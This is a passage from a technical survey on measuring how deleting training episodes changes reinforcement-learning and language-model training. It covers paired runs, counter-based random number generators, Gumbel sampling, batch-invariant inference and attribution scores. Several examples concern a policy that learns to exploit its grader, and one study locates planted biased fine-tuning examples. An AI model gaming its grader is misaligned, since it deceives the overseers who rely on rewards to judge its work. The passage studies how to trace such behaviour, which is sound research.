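A pilot can also miss the effect entirely. Suppose a deletion lowers the return by 50 points on one seed in a hundred, because on that seed the policy never discovers a good strategy, and changes nothing on the others. The average effect is again 0.5 points, but this time it is a decrease. A pilot of 20 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no such seed. In that case the experimenter would see twenty differences of zero and conclude that ρ is almost 1 and the episode is irrelevant. The true standard deviation is about 5 points, for which the formula gives about 780 pairs.

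### How high the correlation can be

Sharma measured ρ in TaxAI, a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households all learn by reinforcement learning. The experiment compared a government that could pay a universal basic income with one that could not. Sharma trained both versions on the same 22 seeds for each of three government objectives: raising GDP, reducing inequality, and a mixture of the two. The correlation between paired runs ranged from 0.917 to 0.993 for GDP per head and from 0.681 to 0.963 for wealth inequality.

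Sharma calculated two confidence intervals for each difference in average outcome, one with the correlation between paired runs and one without it, to show what pairing gained. Under the mixed objective, basic income changed the Gini coefficient of wealth (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) by −0.039. The paired 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while the interval for independent runs ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. For GDP per head, the paired interval was a tenth as wide, so 44 paired runs were as informative as about 4,400 independent ones.

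Sharma suggests that the correlation is so high because training tends to settle into one of a few tax regimes, and the seed largely determines which one. In this explanation, adding basic income adjusts the policy within a regime but doesn't move it to another. The distances between outcomes fit this. For GDP-related outcomes, the difference between the two runs of a pair was typically less than 15% of the difference between runs with different seeds. For wealth inequality it was 50 to 70%, and the correlations were also lower.

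Something similar could happen in a GRPO run. If the seed determines whether the policy discovers an exploit, and deleting one episode rarely changes that, paired runs will be highly correlated. But if the deleted episode was the first successful exploit, removing it could determine whether the policy ever learns the behaviour. The correlation would then be lowest for the episodes an engineer most wants to investigate.

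The evidence comes from one simulator and one intervention, and 22 seeds are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The estimate is 0.681, but by the usual approximation the true value could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.86. Sharma also expects pairing to help less when the seed controls only part of the randomness, when the two versions use their random draws for different purposes, or when short-lived noise dominates the target. Removing one episode is a much smaller change than adding basic income, so it should favour a high correlation, but small differences can grow as the two policies collect different data.

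### The average effect and the effect in one run

The formulas above concern the average effect over seeds, which can be very different from the effect in any single run. The slot-machine learner from Rege's reversal example makes this easy to see. In the baseline run it chooses machine 1 in the second round with probability 0.5, and after the deletion with probability 0.25. Suppose both runs draw the same random number between 0 and 1, and each chooses machine 1 if the number is below its own probability. When machine 2 pays, as it does 99% of the time, there are three possible outcomes:

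| Shared random number | Baseline run chooses | Deletion run chooses | Change in final probability of machine 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Machine 1 | Machine 1 | +0.04 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | −0.91 |
| Above 0.5 | Machine 2 | Machine 2 | −0.004 |

The average effect is −0.22, but no single run shows an effect that size. The deletion does almost nothing on three quarters of the seeds and reverses the learner's final preference on the remaining quarter.

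The effect in one run also depends on how the program turns random numbers into choices. Suppose the deletion run chose machine 1 when the number was above 0.75. It would still choose machine 1 with probability 0.25, and the average effect would still be −0.22. But every baseline run that chose machine 1 would be paired with a deletion run that chose machine 2, and the correlation between paired runs would change from about 0.58 to about −0.57. Pairing would then raise the variance of the difference to 157% of its value for independent runs, whereas under the original rule it reduces the variance to 42% of that value.

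Whether the released model would have exploited its grader without a certain episode is a question about one run. If the training program is fully deterministic, an engineer can answer it with a single pair of runs and no sampling error. But the answer depends on how the program uses random numbers, and another equally reasonable program could give a different one. The average effect does not depend on how the program uses them, so it is the better quantity for checking an attribution score.

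The experimenter must still choose between averaging over continuations of one history and averaging over whole runs. Restarting from a single checkpoint does not measure how the effect varies between histories. Suppose the effect of deleting a certain kind of episode has a standard deviation of 0.8 points between histories and 0.6 points between continuations of the same history. A hundred continuations of one history then estimate the average effect across histories with a standard error of about 0.8 points, while one continuation of each of a hundred histories reduces the standard error to 0.1 points.

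Researchers face the same problem in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) used 75 training seeds and ran the unlearning step with ten seeds for each. The results could depend heavily on the training seed, and adding unlearning seeds typically could not make up for using only one trained model.

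### One baseline run for many deletions

Testing an attribution score requires many deletions, but they can share a baseline. For each seed, the experimenter trains once with all the data and once for each deletion. With *K* deletions and *n* seeds, this takes *n*(1 + *K*) runs, about half the 2*nK* needed if each deletion had its own baseline when *K* is large.

The drawback is that all the measured effects share the baseline's noise. If all pairs of runs with the same seed have the same correlation ρ, the errors in any two measured effects have a correlation of 0.5. A baseline that does unusually well on the chosen seeds makes every deletion look more harmful than it is. If none of 50 deletions has any effect, testing each at the 5% level produces two or three false alarms on average, and with a shared baseline these tend to occur together.

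The shared noise does not matter if the experimenter only wants to rank the deletions, because subtracting the same baseline average from every result changes neither their order nor their correlation with the attribution scores. For ranking, it matters that the deletion runs share seeds with one another.

In online reinforcement learning, the same baseline runs can be reused for every deletion if the experimenter varies the seed for the whole run and deletes episodes by position, such as the third episode of round 10. Studying particular episodes over many possible continuations is less efficient, because the baseline continuations must start from the same checkpoint as the deletion runs. Episodes from the same round can share one set of baseline continuations, but ten episodes from ten different rounds need ten sets.

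### A paired test on a language model

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test of this kind with supervised learning to compare two attribution methods, LoRIF and the earlier LoGRA. Both are versions of influence functions, which use an example's gradient, the target's gradient and the curvature of the training loss to estimate the effect of giving that example slightly less weight. LoRIF saves memory by storing each gradient in a more compressed form than LoGRA does.

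Li and colleagues used GPT2-small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and a training set of 1,024 text sequences. They picked 50 of these sequences at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of these sequences, for a total of 2,550 models. The targets were the losses on 487 held-out passages.

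All 51 models for a seed had the same initial weights, order of examples and division into minibatches. When Li and colleagues removed a sequence, its minibatch shrank from eight examples to seven and the later minibatches stayed the same. Repacking the data would have shifted every later example, and the two runs would have differed in far more than the deletion. They also turned dropout off and used deterministic GPU routines.

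They averaged each effect over the 50 seeds and the attribution scores over the 50 models trained on all the data. For each passage, they calculated the rank correlation between scores and effects across the 50 deletions. The mean correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). The measured effects of single examples therefore contain enough signal for both methods to predict part of their order.

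The intervals are narrower than the evidence justifies. Li and colleagues computed them by resampling the 487 passages while keeping the same 50 deletions and 50 seeds, so the intervals don't reflect how much the result would change with other training sequences. Li and colleagues also don't report the correlation between paired runs or a comparison with independent seeds, so we don't know how much the pairing helped, or how much of the gap between 0.4 and a perfect correlation comes from noise left in the measured effects.

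This is also an easier case than online reinforcement learning, because the other 1,023 sequences were the same in both runs. The deleted sequence also appeared once in each of three passes through the data.

### Single deletions in reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues measured the recollection effects of single records in FrozenLake. The test covered two rounds of training and used 256 retraining runs. It compared the measured effects with TracIn and with RL-IF, both with and without its sampling term:

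| Score | Mean correlation with measured effects | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.538 | 0.165 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.461 | 0.161 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.687 | 0.041 |

The full version of RL-IF has the highest mean, but the standard errors are too large to establish that the sampling term helps. If the errors were independent, the gap of 0.23 between the two versions of RL-IF would be about 1.4 standard errors, and the gap between full RL-IF and TracIn only 0.9. The errors are probably not independent, because the scores come from the same training seeds. Calculating the difference between two scores for each seed would make the comparison more precise, for the same reason that pairing runs does, but Liu and colleagues report only the separate errors.

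They also don't say whether the baseline and deletion runs shared random numbers. They describe the retraining runs in a related test with larger deletions as "independent", and they blame chance events in the environment for the noise in single-record tests. Both remarks suggest they did not pair the runs. It is also unclear whether 256 is the total number of runs or the number for each record. If it is the total, most measured effects could be averages over very few runs.

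In the paper's replay tests over one to five rounds, RL-IF's scores correlated highly with the measured effects, though the correlation declined slowly with more rounds. TracIn did well for one round but failed over longer periods. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* also reports a strong correlation with retraining on recorded episodes.

Replay already pairs the two runs because both train on the same later episodes, so the environment and the policy's random choices add no noise to their difference. If the deletion removes one use of a record and the other minibatches stay the same, the only remaining noise comes from hardware arithmetic and any dropout. A single deletion run would then measure the replay effect almost exactly. High correlations are therefore easier to obtain in replay tests than in tests that collect new data, even when the score is equally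 accurate.

### The case for independent seeds

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that matching the runs is unnecessary. They treat the result of training as a sample from a probability distribution, and define an example's influence as how removing it changes that distribution. On this view, a weak correlation in an ordinary leave-one-out test can mean that the experimenter did too few runs.

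Their evidence comes from a small neural network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. They compared retraining with unrolled differentiation, a method that follows the effect of one example's weight through every training update, much as RL-IF does. In individual runs, the correlation between predicted and measured outcomes was close to zero. As the number of seeds rose into the hundreds, the correlation between the predicted and measured averages approached 90%. The baseline and retrained models used independent seeds.

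The experiment confirms that leave-one-out effects exist and that averaging can recover them without pairing. This is consistent with the variance formula, in which ρ changes the number of runs needed but not the quantity they estimate. Independent seeds are also simpler because the experimenter does not have to keep two programs aligned or worry that a small misalignment has removed the benefit of pairing. However, using hundreds of seeds is practical for a network that trains for 580 steps on a small table of data, but impractical for most language-model runs.

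A correlation across deletions does not depend on the baseline average, so matching the baseline seeds to those of the deletion runs could not have improved the measured ranking much, but sharing seeds among the deletion runs could have. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not discuss sharing seeds this way, and the need for hundreds of seeds suggests that they did not do it.

Their stronger argument is that an average can hide important effects. Suppose every baseline run produces a policy that exploits its grader on half of the test tasks. After a certain deletion, half of the runs produce a policy that never exploits the grader, and the other half produce one that always does. The average rate is 50% in both cases, but an engineer who plans to release one policy would care a great deal about the difference.

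Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose measuring the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance as well as the change in the mean. The Wasserstein distance is how far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small curve-fitting problem, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. Removing a different example shifted the average the most.

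They also compared rankings of 20 random deletions, each covering 10% of the data. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% for the concrete network and 54% for a network that recognises handwritten digits. The overlap between mean and variance was only 8% and 11%, about what two unrelated rankings would produce. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because a variance estimated from 50 seeds has a standard error of about 20%.

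Comparing whole distributions usually takes more runs than comparing averages. Two finite samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so an estimated Wasserstein distance is above zero even when the deletion does nothing. The experimenter must compare it with the distance between two sets of baseline runs. Shared seeds still work here because each run in a pair is a fair sample from its own distribution. If the deletion has little effect and ρ is high, the two samples will nearly coincide, so they will differ less by chance.

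### Influence as a hypothesis test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar concern but measures an item's influence by how easily an observer could detect its deletion from the training set. The observer sees the target after training and guesses whether the training set included the item. If the observer can do little better than chance, the item has little influence.

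Panda and colleagues motivate this with two harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point with probability 0.1, so the average effect is the same. Someone who plans to retrain once would prefer to remove the first, but someone who can train many models and keep the best would prefer to remove the second. The full definition is therefore a curve that gives the lowest possible rate of missed deletions for each rate of false alarms.

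Curves can cross, so they don't always give a ranking. Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of many similar steps, the curve approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ. They use μ as the influence score, with a sign for the direction. If the target is normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in both cases, μ is the average effect divided by σ.

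In the earlier example, an effect of 0.5 points with σ = 10 gives a μ of 0.05. An observer who allows 5% false alarms would detect the deletion only 5.5% of the time. The group of twenty episodes has a μ of 1, and the observer would detect its deletion 26% of the time.

This makes μ useful for deciding whether a deletion is worthwhile, because it compares the effect with the variation an engineer will see anyway. It is less suitable for explaining how a policy learned something, because the same episode with the same average effect would have half the influence in a training set-up with twice the seed noise. Pairing does not change μ, since the observer sees one run and not a matched pair. But pairing can reduce the compute needed to measure μ. When the normal approximation holds, the experimenter can estimate the average effect from paired runs and σ from the baseline runs alone.

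Panda and colleagues point out that measuring μ directly would require hundreds of retraining runs with and without the item. Their f-INE algorithm estimates μ during a single run. At regular points in training, it compares the gradient of a test example with the gradients of two random batches, one with the item and one without. It uses the spread of these comparisons over training as a substitute for the spread between separate runs.

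Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions that included 50 biased examples about Joe Biden. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn. In the fine-tuning experiments, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between training seeds, on average over the full dataset. These results show that f-INE is good at finding planted data and gives fairly stable scores, but not that its μ matches the one that hundreds of retraining runs would produce.

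Applying f-INE to online reinforcement learning would be harder. The algorithm relies on an item having a similar effect at many steps, as in supervised training, where every pass through the data uses the same examples. PPO and GRPO use an episode in a single round and then discard it. Most of the episode's later influence may come through the data the changed policy collects, which comparing gradients within one run cannot capture.

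## Keeping two runs on the same random numbers

Pairing reduces noise only if both runs use the same random numbers for the same purposes. Setting the same seed in both programs does not ensure this, because the generators will produce the same sequence but the programs may use it differently after a deletion.

### Why the same seed is not enough

Most random number generators return the next number in a sequence each time they are called. Suppose a training program uses one such generator for everything. In the baseline run, the policy uses draws 1 to 200 to write a 200-token response, and the next response starts with draw 201. In the deletion run, the slightly different policy ends the first response one token earlier, so the next response starts with draw 200. Every later draw is then off by one, including those for minibatch order and dropout. Neighbouring draws are unrelated, so from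 this point the two runs' random numbers match no better than if the runs had different seeds.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, analyse the same fault in epidemic simulations. In their example, the program draws a random number to decide whether person 1 catches a disease. If person 1 does, the program draws another for the incubation time. The next draw decides whether person 2 catches the disease. If a vaccine protects person 1 in one run, the program skips the incubation draw, and person 2 gets the second number instead of the third. Person 2 may then fall ill in one run and not in the other, although nothing in the model connects the two people.

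Misaligned draws can remove the benefit of pairing, though they do not bias the average difference. Buffalo and colleagues warn that misalignment can even make the covariance between the runs negative, in which case sharing a seed adds noise to the difference.

### Giving every draw an address

Giving each source of randomness its own generator partly solves the problem. In reinforcement learning, the most basic division is between the environment and the policy. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) writes each new state as a fixed function of the old state, the action and environment noise, and each action as a fixed function of the state and separate policy noise. A language-model run would also need separate streams for prompt order, minibatch order, dropout and a random grader. A shorter response then no longer shifts the dropout draws, but it still shifts the draws for all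 later responses, because all responses are sampled from the same stream.

The full remedy is a counter-based generator, which computes each random-looking number as a function *g*(seed, address). It has no internal state, so the same seed and address always give the same number, no matter how many other numbers the program has drawn. The address identifies the event that needs the number. If an event occurs in only one of the runs, the other run doesn't use that event's number, and all other events keep the same numbers.

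For a GRPO run, the addresses could look like this:

| Draw | Address |
|---|---|
| Choice of prompt | "prompt", round, place in the batch |
| Chance event in an environment | "environment", round, episode, step, type of event |
| Token | "token", round, prompt ID, response number, token position |
| Minibatch order | "order", round, pass, response ID |
| Dropout | "dropout", round, pass, response ID, token position, layer, unit |
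| Random grader | "grader", round, prompt ID, response number |

A hash function turns each address into a fixed-length number for the generator. If the program sets minibatch order with an ordinary shuffle, removing one of 64 responses puts the other 63 in an unrelated order. The program can instead generate a random number from each response's address and sort by these numbers, so that removing one response leaves the others in the same order. It should also leave the deleted response's place empty instead of moving the later ones forward.

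Counter-based generators are fast enough for this purpose. Buffalo and colleagues cite timings that compare two standard ones with a common sequential generator. Threefry was about 5% faster, and Philox was about half as fast. Building the addresses takes some extra time, but far less than running a language model.

#### Choosing the address

An address with too little detail can ruin training. If the token address omits the response number, the policy uses the same random numbers for every response to a prompt and writes the same response each time. All the rewards in the group are then equal (unless the grader is random), and GRPO learns nothing. If the address omits the round, a prompt that returns in a later round gets the same random numbers again. Either omission makes both runs differ from ordinary training, so comparing them no longer measures the effect in ordinary training.

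Buffalo and colleagues advise against including anything in an address that the intervention can change, such as the current number of infections. In a training program, this rules out the number of tokens generated so far, and the number of optimiser steps if the deletion can cause the program to skip one. IDs that the program assigns in order of arrival are just as bad, because one missing item renumbers all the later ones.

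A token's address can either include the preceding text or leave it out. If it leaves the text out, the 57th token of a response uses the same noise in both runs even after the responses have diverged. Including the text gives the runs fresh noise from the first difference onwards. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a similar choice for a patient who meets a different nurse in each version of a simulation, and conclude that the modeller has to decide what counts as the same event. Both kinds of address give the correct average effect in a retraining test. Using the position alone is simpler, and it may preserve some correlation when two responses differ by a word and then continue in the same way.

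#### Which draws to share

*OSCC* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shares fewer draws when comparing alternative actions in card games. Both branches of a comparison get the same deal and the same later chance events, but separate random numbers for the players' choices. If one branch ends early, the random numbers it didn't use stay reserved, so the remaining events keep theirs. In 100,000 comparisons in Leduc poker, a very small poker game, this reduced the variance of the difference in returns by 56%, from 41.1 to 18.1, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.56.

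The separation suits hidden-information games, where shared random numbers could reveal an opponent's cards or force both branches into the same choice. In a retraining test, it would remove most of the benefit of sharing random numbers. When a language model answers prompts from a fixed list, token sampling is the main source of randomness in the episodes, so the two runs should share those draws too.

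### A measurement in a wildfire simulator

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) measures how much noise shared random draws remove. In its simulator, FLARE, eight agents fight a fire that spreads at random on a 64-by-64 grid. FLARE can save any moment of a fire together with the states of its random number generators. To measure how much one agent reduced the burning, FLARE runs the next step twice from the saved moment, once with that agent's firefighting and once without it.

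The test covered 32 saved moments, which gave 256 cases (one for each agent at each moment), and 256 pairs of random draws for each case. Moghaddasi compared the variance of the measured effect when both versions of the step used the same draws and when they used independent ones:

| Cases included | Number of cases | Variance with independent draws ÷ variance with shared draws | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
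| All | 256 | 934 | 675 to 1,416 |
| The simulator accepted the agent's action | 195 | 709 | 537 to 1,055 |
| Removing the action changed the treatment of the fire | 180 | 677 | 503 to 1,013 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it leaves out the cases where removing the action changes nothing and shared draws give a difference of exactly zero. A ratio of 677 means that ρ was above 0.998. In this simulator, firefighting can never increase the burning in the same step, but 46.9% of the measurements with independent draws had the wrong sign, compared with none of those with shared draws.

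These figures cover a single step with no learning. Moghaddasi also replayed actions to the end of the episode, again with shared draws. With 16 replays per action, the noise was about as large as the effects, and the one case with 256 replays still missed the precision target Moghaddasi had set in advance. Even with shared draws, two fires can develop differently once an early action has changed one of them. Restoring a sequential generator keeps two branches aligned only while both use the same numbers in the same order, so a long retraining run needs addressed draws.

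### Coupling the choice of tokens

A program also needs a rule for turning shared random numbers into tokens. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 in the baseline run, and 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20 in the run after the deletion. With independent draws, the two runs would sample different tokens 62% of the time.

The simplest rule lays the tokens end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the one that contains a uniform random number *u*:

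| Run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 |
| Deletion | 0 to 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 |

If both runs use the same *u*, they differ only when *u* lies between 0.48 and 0.50, which happens 2% of the time. No rule can make them differ less often, because the baseline run has to choose A two percentage points more often than the other run.

But this result depends on the order of the tokens. In the order A, C, B, the boundaries are at 0.50 and 0.70 in the baseline run and at 0.48 and 0.68 after the deletion, so the runs differ 4% of the time. The mismatch can be much larger with more tokens. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.01 and the first token's share moves to the last, nearly every boundary shifts by one token. The runs then differ 99% of the time, although a perfect rule would make them differ only 1% of the time. This matters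 for language models because their vocabularies have many thousands of tokens.

#### Shared Gumbel noise

A rule based on Gumbel noise does not depend on the order of the tokens. For every token *i* in the vocabulary, the program draws a separate uniform number *U*ᵢ and computes *G*ᵢ = −log(−log *U*ᵢ). It adds *G*ᵢ to the log of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the right probability. The address of each draw must now include the token's vocabulary ID.

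To find out how often two runs agree, let *p* be the baseline probabilities and *q* those after the deletion, and write *E*ᵢ = −log *U*ᵢ. Each *E*ᵢ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The baseline total for token *i* is −log(*E*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), so the run picks the token with the smallest *E*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, and the deletion run picks the one with the smallest *E*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ. Both pick token *i* if every other *E*ⱼ is larger than *E*ᵢ × *r*ⱼ, where *r*ⱼ is the larger of *p*ⱼ/*p*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ/*q*ᵢ. For a given value *x* of *E*ᵢ, this has probability e^(−*r*ⱼ*x*) for each *j*. Multiplying these probabilities together and averaging over *x* gives

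P(both pick *i*) = 1 / (1 + sum of *r*ⱼ over all other tokens)

For the three tokens in the example:

- A: 1/(1 + 0.667 + 0.417) = 0.480
- B: 1/(1 + 1.667 + 0.667) = 0.300
- C: 1/(1 + 2.5 + 1.6) = 0.196

The total is 0.976, so the runs differ 2.4% of the time, slightly more than the best possible 2%. By the same formula, if the best possible rule makes the runs differ with probability *d*, Gumbel noise makes them differ with probability at most 2*d*/(1 + *d*), which is less than twice as often. In the 100-token example, this limit is 2%, compared with 99% for the fixed order.

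SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, already has such a rule. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampling function that takes a seed for each request and generates the Gumbel noise with a hash. An experimenter could compute that seed from the round, the prompt and the response number.

Sharing noise is easier when actions are continuous. A robot policy typically outputs an average action and adds random noise to it. If both runs use the same noise with the same spread, their actions differ by exactly as much as their averages do.

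### How differences spread through a batch

Even a very small difference per token adds up over a long response. If each token differs with probability *d*, given that all the earlier ones agree, a response of 1,000 tokens stays identical with probability (1 − *d*)^1,000:

| Chance that a token differs | Responses that stay identical | Changed responses in a batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 0.6 |
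| 0.0001 | 90% | 6 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 40 |
| 0.02 | 2 in a billion | 64 |

At a rate of 0.02, half of the responses differ by the 35th token. So if such uncertain tokens are common, the two policies in the three-token example are already far apart. A run that has just had one episode deleted should be much nearer the top of the table. As long as no token changes, the deletion run collects exactly the data that replay would have reused.

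Once one token differs between the runs, the policies continue from different text, and the probabilities of the following tokens can differ a lot. The reward may still be the same, for example if both responses reach the correct answer in slightly different ways, but the next update then trains on different text. This moves the policies further apart and makes a difference at each token more likely in the next round.

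### Arithmetic that depends on the batch

All of this assumes that a policy always gives the same probabilities for the same text. On ordinary serving software it does not, because rounding depends on the other requests in the batch. When one response ends early in a deletion run, it changes the batches, and therefore the rounding, for all the responses still in progress. Like a skipped draw in a sequential generator, a change in one response then disturbs unrelated responses.

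Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave SGLang the same 1,319 school-level maths problems at three levels of load, always taking the most probable token so that no random draws were involved. The load alone changed the text of 790 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 from Llama-3.1-70B, but it changed the final answer on only 33 and 16 problems respectively. Pairing may therefore partly survive in the rewards, but it is mostly lost in the text the policy trains on.

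In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) compared these rounding differences with the effect of training on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. For a typical token, the log-probabilities computed by the program that generates responses and the program that trains on them differed by 65 to 96% of the change a whole optimiser step would make. Two runs of the same program with the same settings differed by nearly as much. Deleting one response from a batch of hundreds normally changes only a small part of one step, so on such a system the rounding would hide the deletion's direct effect.

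Making the rounding differences smaller without eliminating them doesn't help either. Zhu and colleagues took a system that gives identical results every time and changed a single number in the input for one token by the smallest possible amount. The log-probabilities of the tokens that followed changed by 69 to 91% as much as they differ between the two ordinary programs. This is probably partly because the model chooses which sub-networks process each token, and a tiny change can alter that choice. Models without this design may be less sensitive.

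#### Software that gives identical results

The solution is batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers for each request in the same way whatever else is in the batch. It has become much cheaper over the past year or so:

- LMSYS reported in September 2025 that SGLang's deterministic mode slowed generation by 34% on average. With further settings for the trainer, two GRPO runs of Qwen3-8B produced identical curves.
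- vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run of Qwen3 1.7B in which the generating and training programs agreed on every bit of the token probabilities. It was 2.4 times slower than the ordinary version.
- Detent, the system of Xin and colleagues, adds 4 to 17% to the time per token in ordinary serving. With a seed for each request, all 512 test responses from each of three models came out identical in different batches. Throughput in that test was 8 to 16% below that of the standard software.
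- Unimatch, the system of Zhu and colleagues, takes 0.98 to 1.04 times as long per training step as the standard software. It keeps the probabilities identical even when the two programs divide the model among graphics processors in different ways.

*LLM-42* (2026) instead has the server generate tokens with its normal fast routines, check them using a fixed order of addition, and redo any that do not match. This makes sense if only a few requests need to be reproducible. When all of them do, as in a retraining test, Xin and colleagues measured a median response time for LLM-42 four to five times Detent's.

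These guarantees have limits that matter for a deletion test. Detent's results match only when both runs use the same hardware set-up and settings. Most systems also need the same number of graphics processors in both runs, because splitting a model across more of them changes the order in which numbers are added. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) proposes adding the numbers in a fixed tree order so that results don't depend on the number of processors. Xin and colleagues found that seeded responses in SGLang's deterministic mode changed whenever one other request in the batch used a different sampling method. An experimenter who tests the policy with greedy decoding should therefore run those requests separately from the training episodes.

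Identical probabilities do not guarantee identical weights either, because the trainer also calculates gradients, which can differ between runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) traces the randomness in training mainly to routines in which many processors add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Unimatch's guarantee does not cover the gradients, and Unimatch uses version 3 of FlashAttention, a common attention routine. LMSYS had to go back to version 2 to make the gradients reproducible. Gradients can differ in replay as well.

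### Asynchronous generation

Large runs often generate new responses while the trainer is still updating the policy. The version of the policy that generates a response then depends on how long other responses take and how busy the machines are. Seeds don't control these delays, so two runs with identical random number streams and batch-invariant arithmetic can still train on different data if a server is slower in one of them.

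The simplest precaution is to alternate between generating responses and training on them. vLLM's developers did this in their demonstration but noted that it is uncommon in large runs. If the real run was asynchronous, a synchronous test measures a somewhat different training process. The experimenter could instead record which version of the policy wrote each part of each response in the baseline run and which update used it, then impose that schedule on the deletion run. Time limits on tools and calls to outside services cause the same problem, which the experimenter can handle by storing and reusing the results, at least for requests that are the same in both runs.

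### How tiny changes grow during training

Even if every other source of divergence is removed, training itself may amplify the change in the weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this with supervised learning in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, changed one slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order, with deterministic arithmetic. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies diverge reliably, but the same change later in training was not.

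Kwok and colleagues measured divergence mainly by averaging the weights of the two final networks in various proportions and checking whether the loss rose in between. A rise means that the networks have settled on different solutions, but they can still perform equally well, so the targets can be highly correlated even when the weights are far apart.

The results are encouraging for language models. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random initial weights, although stability varied greatly between tasks and more pre-training sometimes reduced it. Unlike in a typical chaotic system, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially. GRPO usually starts from a pre-trained model, whereas PPO policies for games and robots usually start from random weights, so early deletions in games and robot tasks are likely to be the hardest to pair. However,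 the two copies always trained on the same data. In online reinforcement learning, their data would also differ, so they would probably diverge more than they did in these experiments.

### Checks before measuring an effect

An experimenter should test the pairing before running real deletions. The most basic check is to run the deletion program with an empty list of deletions. The weights, generated tokens and target should all match the baseline run exactly. Checking the target alone is not enough, because a coarse target such as a success rate can match by chance. The experimenter should also run the two versions on machines with different loads. When Xin and colleagues tested servers for batch invariance, they varied the other requests in the batch, the position of the test request and the amount of text already in the cache, and compared the exact log-probabilities of the first 16 tokens.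 Comparing log-probabilities reveals rounding differences too small to change a token.

An empty deletion does not exercise the code that skips an item, so a program with misaligned streams can pass. The next check is to delete an item that has no effect on training. In GRPO without a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, any response from a group with equal rewards will do, since its advantage is zero. (In PPO, a response with zero advantages may still train the critic.) The final weights should again be identical. If they are not, there are several likely causes:

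- The program used one fewer random number and shifted the later ones.
- It packed the remaining responses into differently shaped batches, which changed the rounding.
- It renormalised the gradient. If the experimenter chose this on purpose, the check needs a version with the original divisor.

Buffalo and colleagues suggest a similar test with a placebo vaccine, which adds random draws to the simulation but protects nobody. They point out that a difference in results proves there is a fault, but identical results don't rule one out. Repeating the check with items from several rounds makes it more convincing.

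If exact agreement is impossible, the experimenter can measure how much difference a meaningless change makes. One option is to change a single weight by the smallest possible amount at the point of deletion and continue training with the same random numbers. If a real deletion changes the target no more than this does, the experimenter can't determine the deleted episode's effect from a single pair of runs and has to average over many seeds.

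The last check is to save the target after every round for about 20 pairs of whole runs, each pair with its own seed, and plot the correlation between the baseline and deletion runs against the number of rounds since the deletion. With exact pairing, the correlation is 1 up to the deletion and normally declines afterwards. Its value in the final round is the ρ that determines how many pairs the test needs, although 20 pairs give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.2 when the true correlation is near zero. A sudden drop in all the pairs at the same round suggests a fault in the program, such as a stream that restarts incorrectly from a checkpoint. A gradual decline is consistent with small differences growing. If the correlation reaches zero well before the end of training, sharing random numbers no longer reduces the noise in the final target. The experimenter can then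 measure the target sooner after the deletion, delete a larger group or do many more runs.

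## Scoring predictions over deleted groups

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests attribution scores on groups of episodes, because a group has a larger effect than a single episode and so takes fewer runs to measure. The experimenter deletes many random groups, retrains after each deletion, and checks whether each group's summed attribution scores put the groups in the same order as the retraining results.

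### Origin and definition

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced the LDS for supervised learning in *TRAK* because they were dissatisfied with existing ways of checking attribution scores. Inspecting the top-ranked examples is subjective, and measuring true leave-one-out effects takes too much compute for large models. Success at a side task, such as finding mislabelled examples, may depend on the details of that task. They proposed that a good attribution method should predict what a model will do after training on any subset of the data. Since most methods score a group by adding up its members' scores, the sum serves as the prediction.

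The idea came from earlier work on datamodels, which are functions that predict a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. Researchers fit them by regression on retraining results, which can require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models. According to Park and colleagues, 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate an LDS.

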